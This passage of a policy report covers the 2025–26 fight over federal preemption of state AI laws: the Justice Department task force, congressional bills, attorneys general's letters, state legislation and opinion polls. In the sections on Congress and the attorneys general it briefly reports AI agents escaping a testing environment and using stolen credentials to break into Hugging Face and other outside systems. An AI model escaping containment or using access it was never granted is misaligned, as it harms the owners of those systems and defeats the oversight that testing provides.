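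### Evidence on innovation itself

The California estimates and the five-state example concern cost. The Colorado projections go beyond cost, but they come from models that assume the costs or lost investment. Compliance costs can reduce innovation by leaving a start-up less money for engineers, but those costs are not evidence that anyone built less. The App Association, which represents small developers, acknowledged that "the full economic impact remains uncertain" in a statement that S&P Global quoted.

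The U.S. Chamber's survey of small businesses offers slightly more direct evidence. A third of owners said they would use less AI if they had to comply with rules like California's and Colorado's, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. But the Chamber is a lobby group, the survey asked owners to predict their own behavior, and most of those owners would not have to follow California's rules. The answers also concern using AI, which matters for productivity but is different from inventing it.

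The European studies do measure innovation, or something close to it. Besides the drop in venture funding, Young and colleagues cite research finding that the number of new mobile apps fell by half shortly after the GDPR took effect. This is good evidence that strict rules can discourage new products, but poor evidence that a patchwork of laws does, because the GDPR replaced differing national laws with a single regulation for the whole EU.

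American privacy law is a closer comparison. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and over 20 states now have one. A presentation by the law firm FKKS (2026) listed Oklahoma and Alabama as the latest, under the heading "The Patchwork: Bigger and the Same". Many of the laws follow similar models, so a new one often adds less compliance work than the first did.

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing privacy laws comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund. In 2022 it projected that 50 state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Unlike the Colorado report, this study addresses the burden that one state's law puts on companies in other states. But it assumes that every state has its own law, and it estimates costs rather than effects on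 innovation.

Every state has its own data-breach notification law. California passed the first in 2002, requiring companies to tell people about stolen data, and by 2018 all 50 states had one, with different deadlines and definitions. Companies complain about the duplication, and Mehta was right to count it as a burden on small ones. The American technology industry grew greatly over the same period, which suggests that the differences were not crippling, though it might have grown faster without them.

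The breach laws also did some good. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. The researchers could measure this because states adopted the laws at different times. Brandeis had this benefit in mind when he compared states to laboratories. A national law adopted everywhere at once would have been much harder to evaluate.

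Illinois's biometric privacy law is the clearest case of a state law keeping a product off the market. It lets people sue companies that collect face scans without consent, and Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the robot recognizes faces. State laws can therefore cause the harm that the task force's supporters describe. But Sony still built the dog and sold it in other states, though giving up a market the size of California would have been harder.

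## What members of Congress and states did

In the year after Trump signed the December order, Congress neither stopped the task force nor passed the national law that was supposed to make it unnecessary. States kept passing AI laws, though more slowly than in 2025. Both parties were divided, and several opponents of the order also wanted a national law.

### Bills against the order

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act on December 17, 2025, six days after Trump signed the order. Apart from its title, the bill is a single sentence that bars the use of federal funds to "implement, administer, or enforce" the order (U.S. Senate, *States' Right to Regulate AI Act*). Ten senators joined Markey, including Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Cory Booker and Bernie Sanders (Axios, *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order*, 2025).

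Congress often uses funding bans of this kind to stop a president's policy without settling whether it is legal. Markey's ban would have forced the Justice Department to close the task force and the Commerce Department to drop its list of onerous laws. It would have done less to stop the lawsuits, because the Justice Department could already challenge state laws before the order, as Sacks told Hewitt. Its lawyers could have kept filing the same cases and said they were using their ordinary powers.

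The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Markey introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 3557*, a summary last updated in April 2026, lists no later action. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was the main Senate sponsor of the 2025 moratorium and had no reason to advance the bill. Markey had planned for this. His office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order* (2025) reports that he also filed the bill as an amendment to a package of spending bills. Congress must pass spending bills to keep agencies open, so a president who vetoes one over a single provision risks a shutdown.

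The amendment was still awaiting Senate consideration on January 7, two days before Bondi created the task force, according to *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026), from Senator Peter Welch's office. The amendment did not become law. In *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order*, a later statement from Senator Markey's office on another Trump proposal, Markey was still asking Congress to pass the bill and accused Trump of "continuing to repay Big Tech's campaign donations".

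As soon as Trump signed the order, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, promised a bill to repeal it outright. He and Chris Murphy of Connecticut introduced that bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, in March 2026. In *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, Murphy's office tied the timing to the White House's new legislative framework, released the week before. Five House Democrats, led by Don Beyer of Virginia, introduced a House version, MeriTalk reported. Like Markey's funding ban, the repeal bill is weak in that it targets one particular order, and Trump could sign another.

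### The March framework and its rivals

The White House framework of March 2026 is the recommendation to Congress that the December order requested. It calls for preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control over zoning for data centers and over their own use of AI in policing and schools. But they could not regulate how companies develop AI, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

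This would almost certainly override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because both put duties on the developers of large models. A court might also decide that the promise about children does not protect California's SB 243, even though that law is meant to keep children safe. The exception is for laws of general applicability, which cover everyone, as a ban on fraud does, and SB 243 covers only companies that run chatbots.

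Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan alternative on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. It would put federal duties on the developers of the most advanced models, whereas the 2025 moratorium offered nothing in exchange for ten years without state enforcement. The draft also covers workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

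The draft pleased few people outside the industry. Roll Call quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, which had published Bullock's analysis of the December order, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

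House leaders did not take it up either. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, told reporters that he supported preemption but would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill, according to the Miami Herald. He did not say which state laws Congress should override or for how long. Some Democrats preferred to wait, and one told the same reporters that they would have their own framework ready by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year".

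Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. It covers only the most advanced models and puts heavier duties on larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports among those duties. California, New York and Illinois impose much the same ones. The sponsors' summary describes them as uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork, so the bill's main effect on large developers might be to give them one regulator instead of three, with rules no lighter than those they already face.

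Over the summer, several AI companies admitted that their agents had broken into outside computer systems, and Congress came under more pressure to act. On September 15, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but did not expect them to move quickly. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI bill that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections.

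Congress found it easier to act on narrower subjects. On January 13, 2026, four days after the task force's launch, the Senate passed a bill by Richard Durbin of Illinois that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill did not require senators to agree on who should regulate AI developers. By early December, Congress had not enacted the White House framework, either of the Obernolte–Trahan proposals, or any of the bills against the order.

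### Disagreement inside both parties

Many Republican officeholders objected to preemption, for different reasons. In November 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called it a subsidy to large technology companies and said it would stop states from protecting children, intellectual property and local power and water supplies. When Trump announced on December 8 that he would sign an order, DeSantis replied that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, although Congress could. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had led 17 Republican governors against the 2025 moratorium, urged Washington in November to drop the new plan, mainly for the sake of children.

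Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia made the purest states' rights argument, writing that states should keep the power to pass their own laws "on AI and anything else". LexisNexis (2025) quoted her to show how the order had divided Republicans. She risked less than most by objecting, because she had already broken with Trump and would leave Congress a few weeks later.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee fought the 2025 moratorium because she feared for children and artists online. But when Trump signed the order, she said she would work with him on the federal framework, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). These positions are consistent if she objected to removing state protections before Congress had replaced them. Republicans who voted against the moratorium therefore did not necessarily oppose preemption.

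The same is true of Democrats. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who had argued against the moratorium alongside Blackburn, called the order "overly broad" but asked Congress to pass "a bipartisan national AI framework". Trahan backed a bill that would override state laws. When Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which became the order's best-known target, he said that he had reservations about it and would prefer a federal approach.

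Much of the disagreement is about whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets minimum duties and lets states add to them, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling stops states from adding anything. Those who object to a patchwork of state laws need a ceiling, because a floor leaves all 50 states free to add their own rules. A call for a national standard could mean either, and many politicians prefer not to say which they support.

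### After the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado put the likely Senate majority at up to 56 of the 100 seats, with victories in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas.

With 56 Senate seats, Democrats can stop most bills but cannot pass them alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so they would need four Republicans, or 11 to override a veto. Trump would presumably veto a bill that repealed his own order, so a repeal is unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029. A Republican bill that preempted state laws and put little in their place now has even less chance, because Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the floor.

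Markey's funding ban has better prospects as part of a spending bill. Such a bill also needs 60 votes and Trump's signature, but Congress must pass one every year, and Democrats could offer Trump something he wants in exchange. They would first have to propose the ban again, because all unpassed bills, including Markey's, the GUARDRAILS Act and the FRONTIER Act, expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

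Democrats have not agreed on a plan for state laws. Van Hollen, one of the senators behind Markey's bill, is challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader, and AI has become part of the contest. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) lists his proposals, which include mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for the risks they create, and a joint committee of both chambers. Van Hollen was answering a letter in which Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" and suggested that the Senate consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Hickenlooper did not mention the task force or state laws in the letter, although the department had gone to court against his state's AI law in April.

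Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that over half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That gives Democrats a reason to act but not a position on preemption, since a voter angry about a data center's water use may have no opinion on whether California should regulate model developers. Hickok and Rotenberg were more concerned with how Congress would work, and considered it a serious mistake for Schumer to have held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors in 2023.

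Some members started on a bipartisan bill before the new Congress met. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer released an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is a Republican from Utah. Jacobs and Beyer had both sponsored the House bill to repeal Trump's order but still sought a federal law that Republicans could accept.

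### The attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws and would have to defend any AI law that the task force challenged. In November 2025, before Trump signed the order, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, formed a group of attorneys general to develop safeguards for AI. OpenAI and Microsoft took part. The group is also called a task force but has no connection to the Justice Department's.

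On November 25, five days after the draft order leaked, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. They cited scams, deepfakes and harmful conversations with chatbots, especially for children and older people, according to a summary by their national association, NAAG (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Letitia James of New York led the letter with her counterparts from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire. The attorneys general of Utah and New Hampshire were Republicans. The letter responded to the plan to put a ban in the defense bill, not to the task force, so it is evidence of opposition to preemption by Congress.

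On September 23, 2026, a group of 26 attorneys general asked for much more in the next large letter, calling on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They were most alarmed by a July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents, and international cooperation to prevent harmful superintelligence, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They also insisted that Congress leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal ones. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison put that condition near the top of his announcement, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

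The attorneys general want federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. They have a stake in this proposal, because it would let them keep all their present powers and gain new ones. But they want strong federal rules and still oppose the task force, which makes it harder for the administration to present its critics as people who prefer 50 sets of rules to one.

The coalition called itself bipartisan, though its 24 state attorneys general included only one Republican, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. It also represented the District of Columbia and American Samoa. North Carolina signed, but Utah and New Hampshire, which had helped lead the 2025 letter, did not. Their attorneys general had not necessarily come to support preemption. A Republican who still opposed it could have refused to sign because the letter also asked for extensive new federal regulation.

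Other Republicans acted without asking Congress for anything. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that in August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in and stop certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. "We intend to take decisive action to protect our citizens," Bird wrote. Oklahoma was the only state to sign both letters, so 40 attorneys general signed at least one. Bird's group did not need a state AI law to make its demand, and the December order does not stop states from investigating companies under their ordinary laws.

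### Laws that states passed anyway

New York responded fastest to the order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, presenting it as a step toward a common standard with California while the federal government fell behind. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dismissed the order as a con by Trump and Sacks. In 2026 he signed two more AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent checks of AI systems and the auditors who perform them.

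Illinois is a better test than New York or California of whether the threat worked. New York's legislators had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and both California bills also predated the order, so their sponsors had already done much of the work. The Illinois legislature passed its safety law for large models in the spring of 2026, when the task force was months old and the department was already in court against Colorado. By September the attorneys general were citing it as an existing law alongside California's and New York's.

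These laws are fairly mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed to gain traction while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" had become law. A legislator might well choose a modest bill out of fear of the task force, but also to win the industry's support or because the governor had vetoed something stronger. Before the task force existed, Newsom vetoed California's first major safety bill for large models in 2024, and in March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a broad bill on the use of AI in important decisions.

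### Did the threat stop other bills?

Critics such as Nesbit predicted that the order would scare states out of legislating. The cases below are the most useful for testing that prediction, though they do not include every AI bill of the year.

| State measure | What happened | Connection to federal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 286, on safety and child protection plans | Did not pass | The White House told state senators that it opposed the bill |
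| Florida's AI bill of rights | The Senate passed it, but the House let it die in the regular session | The White House lobbied in Florida, and the House speaker wanted to leave AI to Washington |
| AI bills in Virginia | Lawmakers held back | MultiState cites the threat to broadband money |
| New York's RAISE Act | Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to narrow it | Uncertain, because companies had also asked for changes |
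| Illinois's law on large models | Became law | Passed after the task force began work |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Became law | Begun before the order and signed after it |

The critics' strongest evidence comes from Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote HB 286 to make developers of the largest models publish plans for safety and for protecting children. In February 2026 the White House told state senate leaders that it opposed the bill and did not think amendments could fix it. The bill failed soon afterward in a legislature that Republicans control, though it might have failed anyway, as most bills do.

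The Florida case is less clear. Governor DeSantis asked for the bill, so the White House did not intimidate him. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, had quarreled with DeSantis and may have welcomed a reason to reject a bill the governor wanted. Legislators' own explanations are useful evidence but not proof, because those who dislike a bill have an incentive to blame Washington for its failure, and those who fear losing federal money may prefer not to admit it.

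In Virginia, the threat to broadband money seems to have added to existing caution. Youngkin had vetoed a broad AI bill before the order. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him in January 2026, which should have made such a bill easier to pass. If lawmakers still held back, the threat is a more plausible reason than it would have been under Youngkin.

New York greatly narrowed the RAISE Act, cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Trump's plans were public by the time Hochul and the legislators settled the changes, so she may have wanted a law that was easier to defend in court. She may also have wanted to match California or satisfy the companies. The signed law is evidence against the charge that the order would frighten governors into silence, but it does not rule out the weaker charge that the order would lead them to sign milder laws.

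In the three states where bills stalled, the pressure came from White House lobbying or the threat to broadband money. None of them is a clear case of legislators giving up because they feared a lawsuit. The closest is Colorado, which replaced its 2024 law in 2026, but its legislators had already postponed that law before Trump signed the order. This matters for judging the task force because the White House can lobby a state senate, and the Commerce Department can threaten to withhold grants, without the Justice Department's involvement.

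The pattern partly supports Haworth's prediction that Democratic states would keep legislating while Republican ones fell behind. New York, Illinois and California, all under Democratic governors, passed laws on AI developers, while the bills in Utah and Florida failed. But Republican legislators also backed strict chatbot bills in 2026, and Virginia's lawmakers held back under a Democratic governor.

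### Why counting laws does not settle it

Brennen's midyear count seems to offer a simpler test of the order's effect. It fell from 121 laws in 39 states in 2025 to 109 laws in 29 states in 2026. A critic could say that the order deterred ten states from passing laws, and a supporter could reply that states still passed 109 in half a year.

Both would be misusing the numbers. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. All four passed AI laws in the first half of 2025, so their schedules could explain why they are among the ten missing states. Some of the other six may not have needed another law because they passed their main AI law in 2025.

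The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many laws states would have passed without the order. For example, the 109 laws they passed could mean that the threat prevented 41 out of 150, or that Trump provoked some Democratic states into adding nine to a planned 100. The order could also have deterred some states and provoked others, with the effects cancelling out in the total.

A count also gives a law creating a study committee the same weight as one that covers every employer in a state. If legislators responded to the threat by replacing one strict bill with two mild ones, the total would rise, and someone who read only that number would conclude that the threat had failed. A count also omits bills that legislators decided not to write.

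Researchers could do better by comparing states with a lot of broadband money at risk to states with little, before and after the order. If the first group passed fewer or weaker AI laws only afterward, the threat would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the states with the most to lose are often rural and Republican, and their legislators may have agreed with Trump about AI from the start. It would help to track changes to the text of bills that already existed in December 2025.

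Legislators' correspondence would be even better evidence. Many states' public records laws cover at least some of it, and messages between the White House and a bill's sponsor could show what officials threatened and what the sponsor changed in response. Critics who want to prove intimidation would learn more from a few such files in Florida and Virginia than from another national count.

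## What opinion polls show

No pollster appears to have asked Americans about the task force by name. One asked about the December order, and several asked whether states should be free to regulate AI. Most Americans want more regulation of AI than they have now, but whether they seem to prefer federal or state regulation depends heavily on the question's wording.

### The one question about the December order

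On December 17–19, 2025, the week after Trump signed the order, Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes it. According to Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns". Another 24% said states should be prohibited from passing them "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations", and 18% were not sure. The published results do not include a breakdown by party.

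The two answer options are fairly balanced, since each includes its side's main argument, but the introduction to them is less fair. Morning Consult told voters that the order "restricts states from enacting their own laws". The order does not do this, so some of the 57% may have been objecting to a ban that Trump had not imposed. In the previous question, Morning Consult reminded voters that Trump had hosted Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other technology leaders at a White House dinner, and asked whether such events give companies undue influence.

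The question also does not mention lawsuits, which are the task force's only job. A voter could think that states should pass AI laws and that the Justice Department should sue over the unconstitutional ones. The sponsor published the results on January 12, 2026, three days after Bondi created the task force. Its press release, Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), does not mention the task force. It describes the 57% as voters who "oppose preemption", although Morning Consult had not used the word "preemption".

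### The same policy in different words

Less than four weeks earlier, the same pollster had found nearly the opposite in a poll for the other side. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% of voters preferred "a single national development policy" on AI, and 29% preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies".

TechNet's question had no "not sure" option, so the fair comparison is with the December voters who picked a side. About 70% of them supported state power, compared with 29% in TechNet's poll.

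Opinion did not swing that far in a month. Two other opponents of preemption polled in November, as TechNet did, and found more support for the states than for Washington. Demand Progress published its results in *National AI Toplines* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, worked with YouGov and published its results in *Poll*. In the table, the share siding with the states comes first.

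| Sponsor | Dates (2025) and sample | The choice | All | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Nov. 22–24; 1,978 registered voters | 50 states' own policies, or a single national one | 29–71 | Not published |
| Demand Progress | Nov. 24–25; 2,257 likely voters | Allow states their own AI laws, or do not | 52–35 | 47–41 |
| Demand Progress | Same poll; 1,529 answered | A federal minimum that states may add to, or a single standard that they may not | 53–34 | 38–46 |
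| Institute for Family Studies | November; about 1,000 people | Oppose or support blocking states through a military spending bill | 57–19 | 43–25 (Trump voters) |
| Tech Oversight Project | Dec. 17–19; 1,800 registered voters | Let states pass AI laws, or prohibit them | 57–24 | Not published |

Each poll's results favored its sponsor's position. TechNet got its result partly because its poll left out the option of a federal minimum that states could exceed, so respondents who wanted strong federal rules had to choose a single national policy. When Demand Progress offered the federal minimum as an option, 53% chose it.

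TechNet also asked about policy on AI *development*. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026), a later survey for the Institute for Family Studies, found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the *use* of AI in businesses and at home. One person could agree with both, as Frazier does. The 62% is therefore weak evidence that voters oppose preempting laws like SB 53, which regulate developers.

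Arguments changed voters' answers much less than question wording did. After its first question, TechNet asked voters about a dozen more, nearly all of which favored a national standard. When it then repeated the first question, support for a single policy rose from 71% to 75%. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) found a similar rise, from 71% to 76%, in June 2025, the month before the Senate rejected the moratorium, with little difference between the parties.

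TechNet's poll also included a small test of the argument that California could end up setting AI rules for other states. Morning Consult asked about half the voters whether "individual states" should be able to control AI development for the whole country, and the others about "large states like California or Texas". In the first group, 64% agreed that they should not, compared with 60% in the second. The gap is small enough to be chance, so naming the large states did not make the argument more persuasive.

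Sponsors sometimes changed the meaning of a result when they announced it. TechNet (2025) reported that 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the statement in the poll was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local governments to set. The Institute for Family Studies claimed majorities against preemption "across parties", but only a plurality of Trump voters (43%) opposed it.

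Mentioning a military spending bill in the Institute for Family Studies' question may also have given people a second reason to say no, though the effect seems to have been small. In June 2025 the institute had asked 763 voters about the ten-year moratorium and found 55% opposed, 18% in favor and 27% unsure (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*).

A much larger poll without a campaigning sponsor had less decisive results. On November 26, 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults whether they would support or oppose "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws" on AI, and no more than 30% chose any one answer.

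### Republicans and preemption

Republicans' views shifted between questions in a Demand Progress poll. They narrowly favored allowing state AI laws, 47% to 41%, but ten questions later they preferred a single national standard to a federal minimum, 46% to 38%. The next question asked whether a federal law with transparency rules should displace state laws, and they leaned toward keeping the state laws, 44% to 40%, though that lead is small enough to be due to chance.

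The phrase "single national standard" may have appealed to respondents, but they had also just answered several questions that described preemption as a fight between Republicans and Democrats. Fewer people were still answering by then, perhaps because some had quit the long survey. The poll's purpose explains the partisan questions. Demand Progress' press release, *Poll* (2025), urged Democratic leaders in Congress to fight preemption, and the pollster, Tavern Research, had asked Democrats what they would think of leaders who supported it.

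Democrats sided with the states more consistently, by 57% to 30% on whether to allow state laws and by 61% to 24% on the federal minimum. Republican politicians can cite polls whether they say their voters oppose preemption or want one national standard.

### Which government should take the lead

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people between February 17 and March 20, 2026, who should "take the lead" on regulating AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments and 33% were not sure. Democrats preferred the federal government to state governments by 57% to 15%, and Republicans by 48% to 15%.

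The center published the figures needed to calculate this poll's sampling error. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people surveyed. With p = 0.52 and n = 1,330, the margin is 2.7 percentage points.

The center also weighted the answers so that the sample would match the country in age, education and other traits, which made the estimate less precise. It reported a "design effect" of 1.68, meaning that its 1,330 interviews were about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.68 gives a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the true share favoring federal leadership was probably between 48.5% and 55.5%. That share may not have been a majority, but chance cannot explain its 37-point lead over the share favoring the states.

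For the 115 independents in the sample, the margin of error is about 12 points, so their differences from the two parties mean little. The margin of error also covers only chance in who took part. Morning Consult gave a margin of two points for both of its polls, but the difference in their wording moved the answers by 41 points.

Another poll seems to contradict Annenberg's. In May 2025, Echelon Insights surveyed voters for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, about the proposed moratorium. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed it, including half of Republicans, according to the group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Voters also trusted states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one, according to *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a digest by Public Citizen,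 which opposes preemption.

The results can be reconciled, because a person can want the federal government to lead without trusting it to do the job well. Many Democrats seem to hold both views. In February 2026 they had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Yet in Annenberg's survey, which began the same day as Pew's, they were more likely than Republicans to want federal leadership.

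Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI in a poll on December 12–15, 2025, which began the day after Trump signed the order. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The states did better than in Annenberg's poll partly because Fox split the federal government into two options, Congress and the president.

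In a May 2026 Fox poll that let voters choose more than one answer, 54% gave the industry "a great deal" of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). These figures total 144%, so many voters wanted at least two of the three involved.

Even in TechNet's November poll, only 17% of respondents wanted the president to decide on AI laws, while 49% wanted Congress to, which is awkward for an administration that acted by executive order. But the question was about who should make the law, and voters may not object to a president acting on a specific danger. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in another YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, in May 2026, 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet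 AI systems for safety and only 4% were opposed. Six months earlier, the institute had found that most voters opposed blocking state laws. Together, its polls suggest that many voters would like strong federal oversight that leaves state laws in place, as the attorneys general requested in September.

### How much regulation people want

On whether AI needs more regulation, pollsters with different sponsors and methods agree much more closely.

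In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). The share who said too little was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026) reported that 57% of 2,840 registered voters wanted "significant" regulation, including 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast.

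Two of the polls are relevant to the supporters' claim that staying ahead of China justifies lighter rules. When Fox asked voters in December to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to keep ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose careful development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 79% of Republicans, by Public Citizen's account. In TechNet's poll, 69% of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster, but TechNet did not ask what they would give up to stay ahead.

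These results suggest that people oppose removing state AI rules without replacing them. They are weak evidence of opposition to preemption in general, because a strict federal law could satisfy the same people.

### Awareness and votes

Nobody has measured how many Americans know that the task force exists, but the number is probably small. In the Tech Oversight Project's poll, 44% of voters had no opinion of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who gets far more attention than the task force. A third of Annenberg's respondents could not say which government should lead, although 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

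In a good poll, pollsters would first ask whether people had heard of the task force. They could then tell half of them that the Justice Department is suing to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and the other half that it is challenging state AI laws it considers unconstitutional. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference between the two groups' answers would show how firm opinion is.

Polls are even less reliable at predicting votes. Demand Progress asked likely voters how they would react if their member of Congress supported blocking state AI laws. About 46% said they would be less likely to vote for the member, and 30% said more likely. But such questions leave out the candidate's party and other issues, such as prices and immigration, that voters also consider in an election.

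Toscano and Stone ran an experiment in a survey of almost 6,200 people, drawn heavily from six states. They told each person about a candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Because the positions were assigned at random, differences between the groups can be attributed to the position.

Republicans nationally were close to neutral about a candidate who supported preemption. Republicans in the states that Trump won most heavily disliked a Republican candidate who supported it, while those in the most Democratic states liked such a candidate. Toscano and Stone concluded that no "pro-AI positions" win votes, which does not fit their result for Republicans in Democratic states. They also advised treating what people say about changing their votes with some skepticism.

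Many midterm voters said that AI and data centers mattered to their choice, but opposition to data centers had been growing faster than demand for regulation. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center resurveyed mostly the same people in June and July 2026, opposition to new data centers in their area had risen from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI had gone from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error.

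## What the task force did in court, and how people reacted

The Justice Department appears to have entered only two cases against state AI laws by early December 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had started both, and the department did not publicly credit the task force with either. The department's lawyers relied mostly on arguments other than interstate commerce and preemption, the two grounds that Bondi's memo specified.

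### What lawyers expected

In the winter of 2025–26, many lawyers shared Bullock's doubts about those two grounds. There was little federal AI law to preempt state laws, and the 2023 pork case had weakened the commerce argument. The producers in that case said that California was in effect regulating farms in other states, but all nine justices refused to strike down a law for that reason alone when it treats local and outside businesses alike. California's AI rules can therefore still be constitutional even if every AI company in the country ends up following them, as Sacks predicted.

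Five of the nine justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and four would have let their case continue. The argument might therefore still succeed against a state AI law that cost companies a great deal and did residents little good. But the department would need evidence of those costs, and the existing estimates are poor.

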